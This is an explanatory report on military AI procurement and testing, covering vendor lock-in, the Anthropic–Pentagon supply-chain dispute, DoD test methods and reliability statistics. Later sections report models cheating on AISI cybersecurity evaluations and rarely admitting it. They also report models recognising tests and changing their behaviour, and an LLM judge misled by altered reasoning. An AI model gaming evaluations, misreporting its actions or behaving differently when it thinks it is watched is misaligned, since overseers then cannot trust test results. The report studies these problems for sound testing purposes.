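A force can lose the use of its software even when the supplier means no harm. If the depot's detector has to contact a licence server every month, an unpaid bill or jamming could shut it down. A clause can make that a breach of contract, but keeping the detector running requires copying the software onto the force's own computers and removing the licence check. If a model runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can still turn it off, whatever the terms of the contract.

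The Council on Foreign Relations describes contract termination as the last resort for enforcing these terms. It is an awkward penalty because the force also loses the system. The memorandum therefore directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to the previous policy. A second vendor helps only if its model has already passed the force's tests.

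### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that made these clauses famous began as a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

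Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that existing law on surveillance was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

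Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

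Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In the supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations. A day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote "I think we are very close here."

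Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each law go to a different court. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

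The rulings reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. It had enforced contract terms in good faith and could not reach Claude once deployed | Yes, by 2 votes to 1. Training Claude to refuse tasks can count as manipulation, whatever the motive |
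| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because of the contract dispute, so there was no retaliation |

Much of the conflict comes from the different wording of the laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

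The appeals ruling remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the petition was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will grant the petition, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases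 since 2018.

### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government's case is about accountability. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither chooses a company's usage policy. A commander with five suppliers might have to follow five sets of limits. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a limit. A unit under attack could not wait for that call. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

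Anthropic argues that a model can be too unreliable for a use even when that use is lawful. The company that trained a model has usually seen more of its failures than the buyer has, and Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its limits on use on this knowledge. Anthropic told the court that the limits also came from its values.

The argument from reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Tests can show whether a model is good enough to control a weapon, and the answer may change with the next model. Tests can also show whether a model collects more data than a user asked for, but not how much surveillance the law should allow. A supplier has no special authority on that question, though it can decline to sell.

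Michael's fear of interference during an operation has less support. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a deployed model. Restrictions added in training are a better reason for concern. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A military can test for such refusals before deployment, although no test will find them all.

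If a military follows the government's position and signs a contract for any lawful use, it removes the supplier's limits and loses the warning they provide about where the model may fail. It then has to set its own limits and pay for the tests to support them. It can still require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses in writing, which gives it most of the supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a veto.

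A military that accepts a supplier's limits on how its AI may be used needs to check them against its war plans before signing. The contract should fix those limits for its full term and settle any exceptions in advance.

Under either approach, the government itself may ban the system. The National Law Review argues that the appeals ruling could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid. Contractors are also unsure whether the ban covers Claude when it is built into an accounting tool or another company's software. CSIS wants suppliers to disclose which underlying models and components their products contain. A force with that list could find what it had to replace, but it might not be able to replace it in time. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, while approval to put new software on its networks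 can take up to 18 months. A planner who waits for a ban before seeking approval for a second supplier's software could therefore be without a replacement for a year.

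## How is a military AI system tested?

A force needs evidence that an AI system works, whichever supplier it uses. Testers usually start with the model alone, then install it in the vehicle or weapon, add operators, and finally give it to a unit in an exercise. The early stages are cheap and allow thousands of trials, but they leave out most of what makes war difficult. An exercise includes many more of those difficulties but may produce only a handful of results.

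The main US rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. Manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The guidebooks for developmental testing include the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and one on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). Lugo and Davis also list two documents that the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, issued in 2024: a framework for test strategies and more detailed guidance on testing AI.

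The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the tank-finder does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them are better developed. It therefore applies to a drone's target recogniser but not to the chatbots and agents that the Pentagon has been adopting quickly.

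### The model alone

Under the manual, testing the tank-finder begins with dividing images into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and use another to adjust its settings. They share a third with the testers so both can check the finished model on the same cases. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It shares no images with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. For the tank-finder, these could be footage from a new region and frames corrupted by a weak radio link.

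The usual measures are accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, recall is the share of real tanks that it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. In the earlier test of 1,000 images, the model had 94% accuracy, 90% recall and 82% precision. When only ten in 10,000 images contain a tank, its precision falls below 2%, but its accuracy is still 95%. Software that never reported a tank would be 99.9% accurate on those images, so a buyer who specifies accuracy alone could pay for a useless product.

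Each figure also needs to be based on enough images. If the model finds 180 tanks out of 200, its true recall probably lies between 85 and 93%. If only 20 of those tanks are under nets and it finds 16 of them, its recall under nets could be anywhere from 58 to 92%. Testers who want a precise figure for nets need many more images of tanks under them, even if the overall figure looks precise.

Testers can't photograph a tank in every combination of conditions, but they can choose combinations efficiently. Suppose light, weather, terrain and camouflage each have three settings. That makes 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every possible pair of settings. This method, called combinatorial testing, will catch a model that fails whenever fog and nets occur together, but it may miss one that fails only in fog, under nets and at dusk. The manual also mentions fuzz testing, which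 feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems. If two tank-detection systems give conflicting results for the same image, at least one is wrong, so testers know to examine that image.

A model that passes this stage is worth installing on a drone. The result does not apply even to a model retrained on the same images because, according to the manual, training on the same data can produce a different model each time.

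### The model on the drone

A model that runs well on a developer's computer may be too large for a drone's processor. If so, engineers compress it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Compression changes some of the model's scores, so the compressed version needs testing too.

Testers then fly the drone over a range where they know the position of every vehicle and decoy. They measure which tanks it finds, how quickly it reports them and how accurately it places them on a map. If the processor takes two seconds to analyse an image and the software then calculates the tank's position from the drone's current position, a drone flying at 20 metres a second will place the tank 40 metres too far along the drone's path. An image test would not reveal this error, because the software detected the tank correctly.

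Most drones of this kind contain several models, and according to the manual, testers should assess their combined results. If one model keeps the camera on the right area in 90% of passes and another recognises 90% of the tanks in view, the drone will find about 81% of the tanks, provided the two models fail independently. A successful test shows that the whole drone met its requirement in the conditions flown, but it doesn't yet show that a soldier can use it.

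### Operators and exercises

In the next stage, crews from ordinary units replace the engineers. The manual lists workload, response time and ease of use among the things to measure. It also requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

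A fair trial has crews search similar footage with and without the software, in random order so that practice does not favour either method. The footage has to include cases that the software gets wrong, or the trial cannot show how crews respond to errors. Crews can also spoil the results by distrusting the software too much. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Pentagon's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which test pilots could override an AI that flew in air combat and often did so too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. The tank-finder passes this stage if crews find more tanks with it than without it in the time they have, without sending many more false reports to the artillery.

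The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, if software lets a brigade find 30 tanks a day instead of 20, but its guns have enough ammunition to engage only ten, the extra detections may create work for the staff without helping the brigade fight better.

Testers can discover this only by giving the drones to a whole unit and letting an opposing force hide, jam and deceive. They measure the time from sighting to strike, the enemy vehicles destroyed, the unit's own losses and the share of time the drones are fit to fly. They compare the results with those of a similar unit without the drones, or of the same unit in an earlier exercise. A pass means that the drones helped that unit against that opponent. Five mock battles are a good way to find unexpected problems, but far too few to measure how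 often a rare error occurs.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the force wants to show that the drone completes a task without failure at least 99% of the time. If its true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers choose n so that a drone that falls short of R would have only a small chance of passing. For a confidence level C, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, which gives the number of trials needed when there are no failures:

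n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, which is ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(0.99) rounded up. If the system fails once, it doesn't pass unless the testers planned for a failure and ran more trials.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
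| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A team that flies 20 trials a day can show 99% reliability in 15 days, but showing 99.9% would take 150 days. Good products can also fail the test. A drone that is 99.9% reliable has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, so a supplier might reasonably ask for the longer test that allows one failure.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but in practice they often are not. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 300 of one tank in a ten-second pass, but they all share the same light, angle and background. Separate passes on the same flight share the weather, the crew and the state of the lens. In the extreme case where all ten passes on a flight succeed or fail together, 300 successful passes on 30 flights count as only 30 trials and demonstrate 90% reliability instead of 99%. Testers learn more from 30 extra flights on different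 days and over different ground than from 300 extra passes on one afternoon.

Some errors are so serious that even a very low rate is unacceptable, and showing that the rate is low enough can take an impractical number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the drone mistakes a school bus for a tank less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need 29,956 encounters without a mistake. An overall average can also hide failures in rare conditions. If 1% of flights take place in fog, a drone that fails on half of its foggy flights can still be 99.5% reliable overall. A commander planning an attack in fog therefore needs to know how reliable the drone is in fog.

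The count of successes restarts at zero each time the model is updated. However, a supplier who submits enough versions will eventually pass by luck. If ten versions in a row are each just short of 99% reliable, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 299-trial test. The final report should list every attempt, because an official who sees only that report would otherwise not know about the earlier failures.

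### Simulation and its validation

Simulation lets testers run thousands of trials cheaply and try things that would be dangerous on a range. The manual refers to live, virtual and constructive environments. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, they use simulators, and in constructive testing the software simulates the people as well. Testers can combine all three, for example by flying one real drone alongside 50 simulated ones.

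The results are only as good as the simulator, so the manual requires testers to validate it, and especially to check how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. They can do this by running the same cases in the simulator and on the range. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will find the tank in 38 of 40 passes, but the real drone finds it in 30. That gap is much too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated tanks have cleaner edges than real ones, or the simulated camera doesn't shake. More simulated runs would make the prediction more precise, but they wouldn't correct an error like that.

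Testers should check the simulator against flights they did not use to adjust it, because a simulator adjusted to match those 40 passes may fit those passes and no others. Accurate predictions over summer farmland do not show that the simulator will be accurate over snow, and nobody can fully validate a simulation of an enemy's secret jammer. In those cases, testers can still use the simulator to find failures and then try to reproduce them on the range.

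### Red teams and benchmarks

Red teams look for failures that an enemy could cause on purpose. Besides data poisoning, the manual requires testing against interrogation, evasion and extraction. A red team might send the tank-finder many pictures to learn which features trigger an alert, then paint a tank so that the model does not detect it. It might also try to recover details of the training images from the model.

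Red-team results do not fit the formula, because the team picks its attacks. If it defeats the model in 12 of 20 attempts, that does not mean the model will fail 60% of the time in the field. If all 20 attempts fail, the force has learned only that this team could not defeat the model with the time and access it had. The team should therefore report what it knew about the software, whether it had a copy and how long it spent on the attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that the Pentagon's own staff do this work, since outside suppliers are unlikely to match their knowledge of secret threats. After developers repair a weakness, a new attack is a better test than the old one, because retraining may have taught the model to recognise only the patterns the team used.

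A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, so a buyer can compare several suppliers' models on equal terms. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for systems with open-ended uses. It proposes a shared collection of military benchmarks that suppliers would have to complete before winning a contract. These would measure qualities including correct identification in satellite images, consistency with the rules of engagement, speed, and resistance to manipulation.

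The proposal would help a force choose between products. It would help less in deciding whether the best one is good enough, because a benchmark ranks models on its own tasks, which may differ from the drone's mission. Benchmarks also become less useful as their questions circulate and end up in training data. A force can slow this by keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly, but the changes make scores from different years harder to compare.

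### Monitoring after fielding

The conditions of war change after the last trial, so the manual calls for testing to continue once the system is in service. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Test organisations must help detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and support measures such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version if performance drops.

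Software can detect changes in the incoming images fairly easily. It compares the brightness, terrain and spread of the model's scores with those in the test data and warns that the drone has left familiar conditions. Measuring the model's errors is harder. Crews look at its alerts, so they soon learn how many are false, but nobody looks at the images it didn't flag. If there are ten tanks in 10,000 images and the model misses one, a reviewer who checks 1,000 of the unflagged images has only about a one in ten chance of finding it. A unit would learn more by regularly flying the drone over a few of its own tanks, parked and camouflaged as the enemy's would be, and counting how many the model detects.

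### Testing agents

An image recogniser gives one answer per image, which testers can mark right or wrong. An agent is harder to mark because it takes many steps and chooses its own sources. In an August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly Western military documents. They found that these practices depend on eight assumptions about the system under test. Agents weaken all eight, including the assumptions that testers can group similar cases and sample from each group, that they know the inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent and that the objective stays fixed.

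One of the paper's scenarios shows how grouping can fail. An agent that manages forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan might class both as "reassign a unit" and test only one, even though the second could lose the battle.

Repeated trials of an agent are also less informative. Each step shapes the next, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different plan, and an agent with a memory carries information from one trial into the next. Two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may receive different plans without either having made a mistake. Clearing the memory before each trial makes the trials more independent, but it also makes the tested agent unlike the fielded one, which will have weeks of memory. Testers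 could instead save several realistic memories, including one with false reports, and start separate trials from each.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think that four narrower claims are within reach if the methods mature:

- The agent works acceptably in one defined role and set of conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, though an enemy makes such a definition harder to write for war.
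- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules and blocks any that break them.
- Testers have measured how much the agent's results vary from run to run.

The third has the firmest basis, because a block on moving the screening unit without a commander's approval works however the agent reasons, but it protects only against actions that someone thought to forbid. The second is hard to do at scale because an agent may take hundreds of steps and people cannot read them all. Developers increasingly use another language model as the judge, but the paper cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The judge needs testing too, and Richard and colleagues would use it to sort cases for human review, not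 to certify a system.

They also want test evidence to have an expiry condition and a named owner, so that someone has to decide whether it still holds after the agent has been in service for a while. They argue largely from logic. They ran no trials of their own and interviewed only a dozen experts, whom they found through personal contacts. Secret programmes may already have better methods.

Agents can also cheat on tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or probed the scoring software. When AISI asked the models about it, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the cheating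 comes from how developers trained them. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and AISI warned that it is especially dangerous where unintended actions have serious consequences, such as in military decision-making. Testers who record only whether the agent completed the task would miss the cheating, so they need to record every action the agent took.

### Models that suspect a test

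Unlike the tank-finder, recent frontier models can often tell a test from real use and could deliberately change their behaviour in response. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026.

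A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. Anthropic's own audits looked for cases where models did act on it by examining their internal state. The audits linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

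If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a dangerous action, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of such actions is below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and may behave differently when it has no suspicion, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when unsuspecting. From those 40 runs, testers can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7%. Even fewer runs may count, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

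A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, which it did in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

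Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real work. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61% of the time, but those that thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick.

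Hsu and Arnesen then tried changing what they told the models. Saying that a test was under way made no significant difference, but naming its purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves, depending on the purpose the model infers. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, which came from a programming tool, so the size of the gap may be quite different in a headquarters.

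A buyer can still use the scores from such tests to compare models, even if the percentages are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The company warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A force that buys a test suite for agents should therefore expect to keep rebuilding it.

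Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognize by running the agent on live data while the staff work without seeing its advice. The reports it reads are then real, so they have none of the inconsistencies that reveal a simulation. This works for an agent that only advises, but one that sends orders or moves supplies needs responses to its actions, which the testers would have to invent.

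Armed forces use the same software in exercises and in war, so an agent could also mistake a real operation for an exercise. In OpenAI's study, the models' output on 5 to 24% of real tasks included a suspicion that they were being evaluated. During an operation, an agent that made this mistake might treat a real warning as part of an exercise and carry on. Testers can look for this by giving an agent real records that resemble an exercise, but they cannot rule it out. A force should therefore put the limits on dangerous actions in separate software that works the same way whether or not the agent treats the situation as real.

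## Can testing be made faster without being made weaker?

Showing that a drone is 99.9% reliable takes about 150 days at 20 trials a day, and the trials have to start over after every update. In that time the enemy may change its equipment more than once. A force therefore has to decide how much evidence to wait for, and people who study this disagree about whether testing delays or helps the adoption of AI.

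### The case for haste

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 treats delay as a military risk. It calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", orders officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, and tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Under the strategy, units would try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Funding will then depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions.

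A rough calculation shows why this argument is serious. Suppose ten drones a month attack the depot described earlier, and the guards spot four of them in time by eye and ear. A detector available now would warn them of eight, and six more months of testing and repair would improve it. If the commander waits those six months, 36 of the 60 drones will arrive without warning. With the unfinished detector only 12 will, and engineers can keep improving it while the guards use it.

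Ukraine cut testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Steckler thinks this works for drones that are cheap, plentiful and mostly flown by people, but that a next-generation fighter probably needs years of evaluation.

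The depot's calculation also holds only if someone has tested the detector enough to know that it catches eight drones in ten. Suppose it catches only two in ten under jamming, but nobody has tested it that way, and the guards have stopped watching the sky because they trust it. If the enemy jams every attack, 48 of the 60 drones will arrive without warning, and the depot would have been safer with no detector. Fielding an imperfect system early is worth the risk only if the force knows at least roughly how often it fails.

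### Does testing slow adoption or help it?

Critics of haste reply that soldiers refuse tools they do not trust, so a force that skips tests may quickly deliver AI that nobody uses. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks article, that operators will bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a Center for a New American Security study by Josh Wallin, adds that a model may learn tactics that improve its performance but make operators reluctant to adopt it. Wallin also points out that errors are cheapest to fix early in a project. At the study's launch, Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, warned that a race with China could squeeze out testing and leave troops to discover the faults in battle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as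 Tactics*.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, and he gives examples of the problems haste can cause. Replicator fielded Switchblade drones fairly quickly, but they performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had not prepared them for jamming there. THAAD, a missile defence system, was contracted in 1992, but the first one did not enter service until 2008. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and quality control problems had led to years of failed tests.

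Another of his examples supports the other side. The Navy bought the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in response to an urgent request it received in 2011. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy could not use it in operations until 2019, and by 2024 it had decided to get rid of it. Development and testing both continued between 2013 and 2019, so it is unclear how much of the delay the tests caused.

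The evidence on trust is mixed. A defence official told Steckler that during fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to missing doctrine and training, which tests alone would not have supplied. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2024 evaluation by the 18th Airborne Corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. US forces nevertheless went on to use Maven against thousands of targets. It is far faster than people and may have improved since the evaluation, but no newer accuracy figure is public.

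Soldiers may ignore untested software or rely on it too much. Tests help with both problems if crews get the results in a form they can use, such as a warning not to depend on a detector during jamming.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports independently to the secretary of defense and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

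On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and which slowed weapons deployment. He gave officials seven days to issue layoff notices and end the office's contractor support, and said the changes would save over $300 million a year. Former defence officials thought the cut could get weapons into use faster but would remove an independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

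Sources give different figures for the size of the cut. The main official review is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Members of Congress quote its total for civilian posts in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a lower figure for the staff.

| What is counted | Before | After |
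|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, GAO's total | 126 | 30 |
| Authorised civilian posts, adding up GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| All staff, according to Military Times | 94, including 82 civilians | About 45 |

The breakdown suggests the office has regained some posts. Space and strategic warfare, for example, fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9, but land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

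GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO says several factors contributed.

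The office's coverage is especially limited for rapid programmes. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier". Staff feared the services might use this tier to avoid tests. Congress had already funded more oversight of these programmes in fiscal year 2024, so the gap probably began before the cut.

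Congress has pushed back. ArcaMax reported that the January 2026 congressional spending agreement provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. According to the members' letter, the Pentagon had still not given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026.

This is good evidence that oversight became weaker. It does not show that any weapon reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught, or that weapons now arrive sooner. Both will be harder for outsiders to check because the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view on 30 July 2026. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).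 That risk is plausible, but the law requires the office to give Congress a version that needs no such protection.

Restoring the posts alone would not give the Pentagon a way to test frontier models. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The AI office's responsible-AI team began work on clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and an order to return to in-person work.

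### Shortcuts that keep the evidence

A shortcut preserves evidence if the force can still say afterwards which version worked, in what conditions and how often. Some of the largest time savings don't affect that evidence, because they come from speeding up other approvals. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish the slow security check that lets software onto a network from the test of whether it does its job. They would make provisional security approval, with continuous monitoring, the default for models that change often. The performance test would remain separate and independent, however fast the security check became. This adds some security risk, since monitoring may detect a weakness only after someone has exploited it.

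*Reusing another service's results* saves time when the equipment and conditions match. Suppose the Navy has flown 59 approaches at a harbour in each of four conditions (heat, cold, satellite jamming and flocks of birds) without a miss. If the depot is buying the same version, it can probably accept the first three results. It should repeat the bird tests, because crows over a field may look different on radar from gulls over water. That cuts the flying from 236 approaches to 59. The Pentagon calls this kind of reuse reciprocity, but Kane and Chaudhry report that in practice it often still means repeating the whole review.

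*Automated retesting* suits software that changes often. A computer that replays each recorded approach in ten seconds can test a new version of the detector on 2,000 of them in under six hours. Flying that many at 20 a day would take 100 days. The replay would catch an update that made detection worse in rain if the recordings include rain, but it cannot show how the detector handles a drone that nobody has recorded. It also works poorly for an interceptor or an agent, whose actions change what happens next. People also need to check any tests that AI writes, since a faulty test can pass faulty software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's September software instruction requires AI-written tests to get the same or similar review as handwritten code.

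*Shared ranges and simulators* spare each programme the work of building its own. CNAS recommends common, validated simulation tools that may include models of enemy threats. But an error in a shared simulator can mislead every programme that uses it. CNAS also wants test-safety rules to reflect the different risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. That could speed up trials, but the rules still have to protect people nearby, since a drone boat's sudden acceleration threw a captain off a support vessel into the sea.

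*Testing beside development* finds faults before they become expensive to fix. GAO reported in December 2025 that policies for the acquisition routes that account for most Pentagon weapons spending largely did not provide for involving testers early. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to the members' letter. Testers who spend months with developers may start to share their hopes for the product. A force can limit this by having someone outside the team make the final judgement.

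*Approvals limited in time or place* can save time and also produce evidence. Suppose the depot's detector will eventually direct an interceptor. A 30-day trial at one depot would probably miss the fault described earlier, in which the detector mistakes one friendly drone in 1,000 for an enemy. The force could instead approve the detector at 20 depots for 30 days, with the interceptors disconnected, and log every drone it would have attacked. At ten friendly drones a day per depot, that provides 6,000 passes, and the chance of seeing no mistake falls to about one in 400. The guards get the detector's alarms immediately, and the interceptors put no friendly drone at risk. The trial works as a test only if officials read the logs before renewing the approval.

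### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth applied several of these ideas in a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026. The memorandum covers counter-drone equipment with or without AI, so it would apply to the depot's detector. ExecutiveGov lists its main provisions, and the department's release appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

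| Provision | Likely effect on evidence |
|---|---|
| A single process to approve tested systems for networks in days or weeks, not months | Little, if the time saved was mostly waiting |
| Faster approval of radio frequencies | None on whether the system detects drones |
| No repeat safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk | Preserves it for unchanged equipment, but is risky for retrained software |
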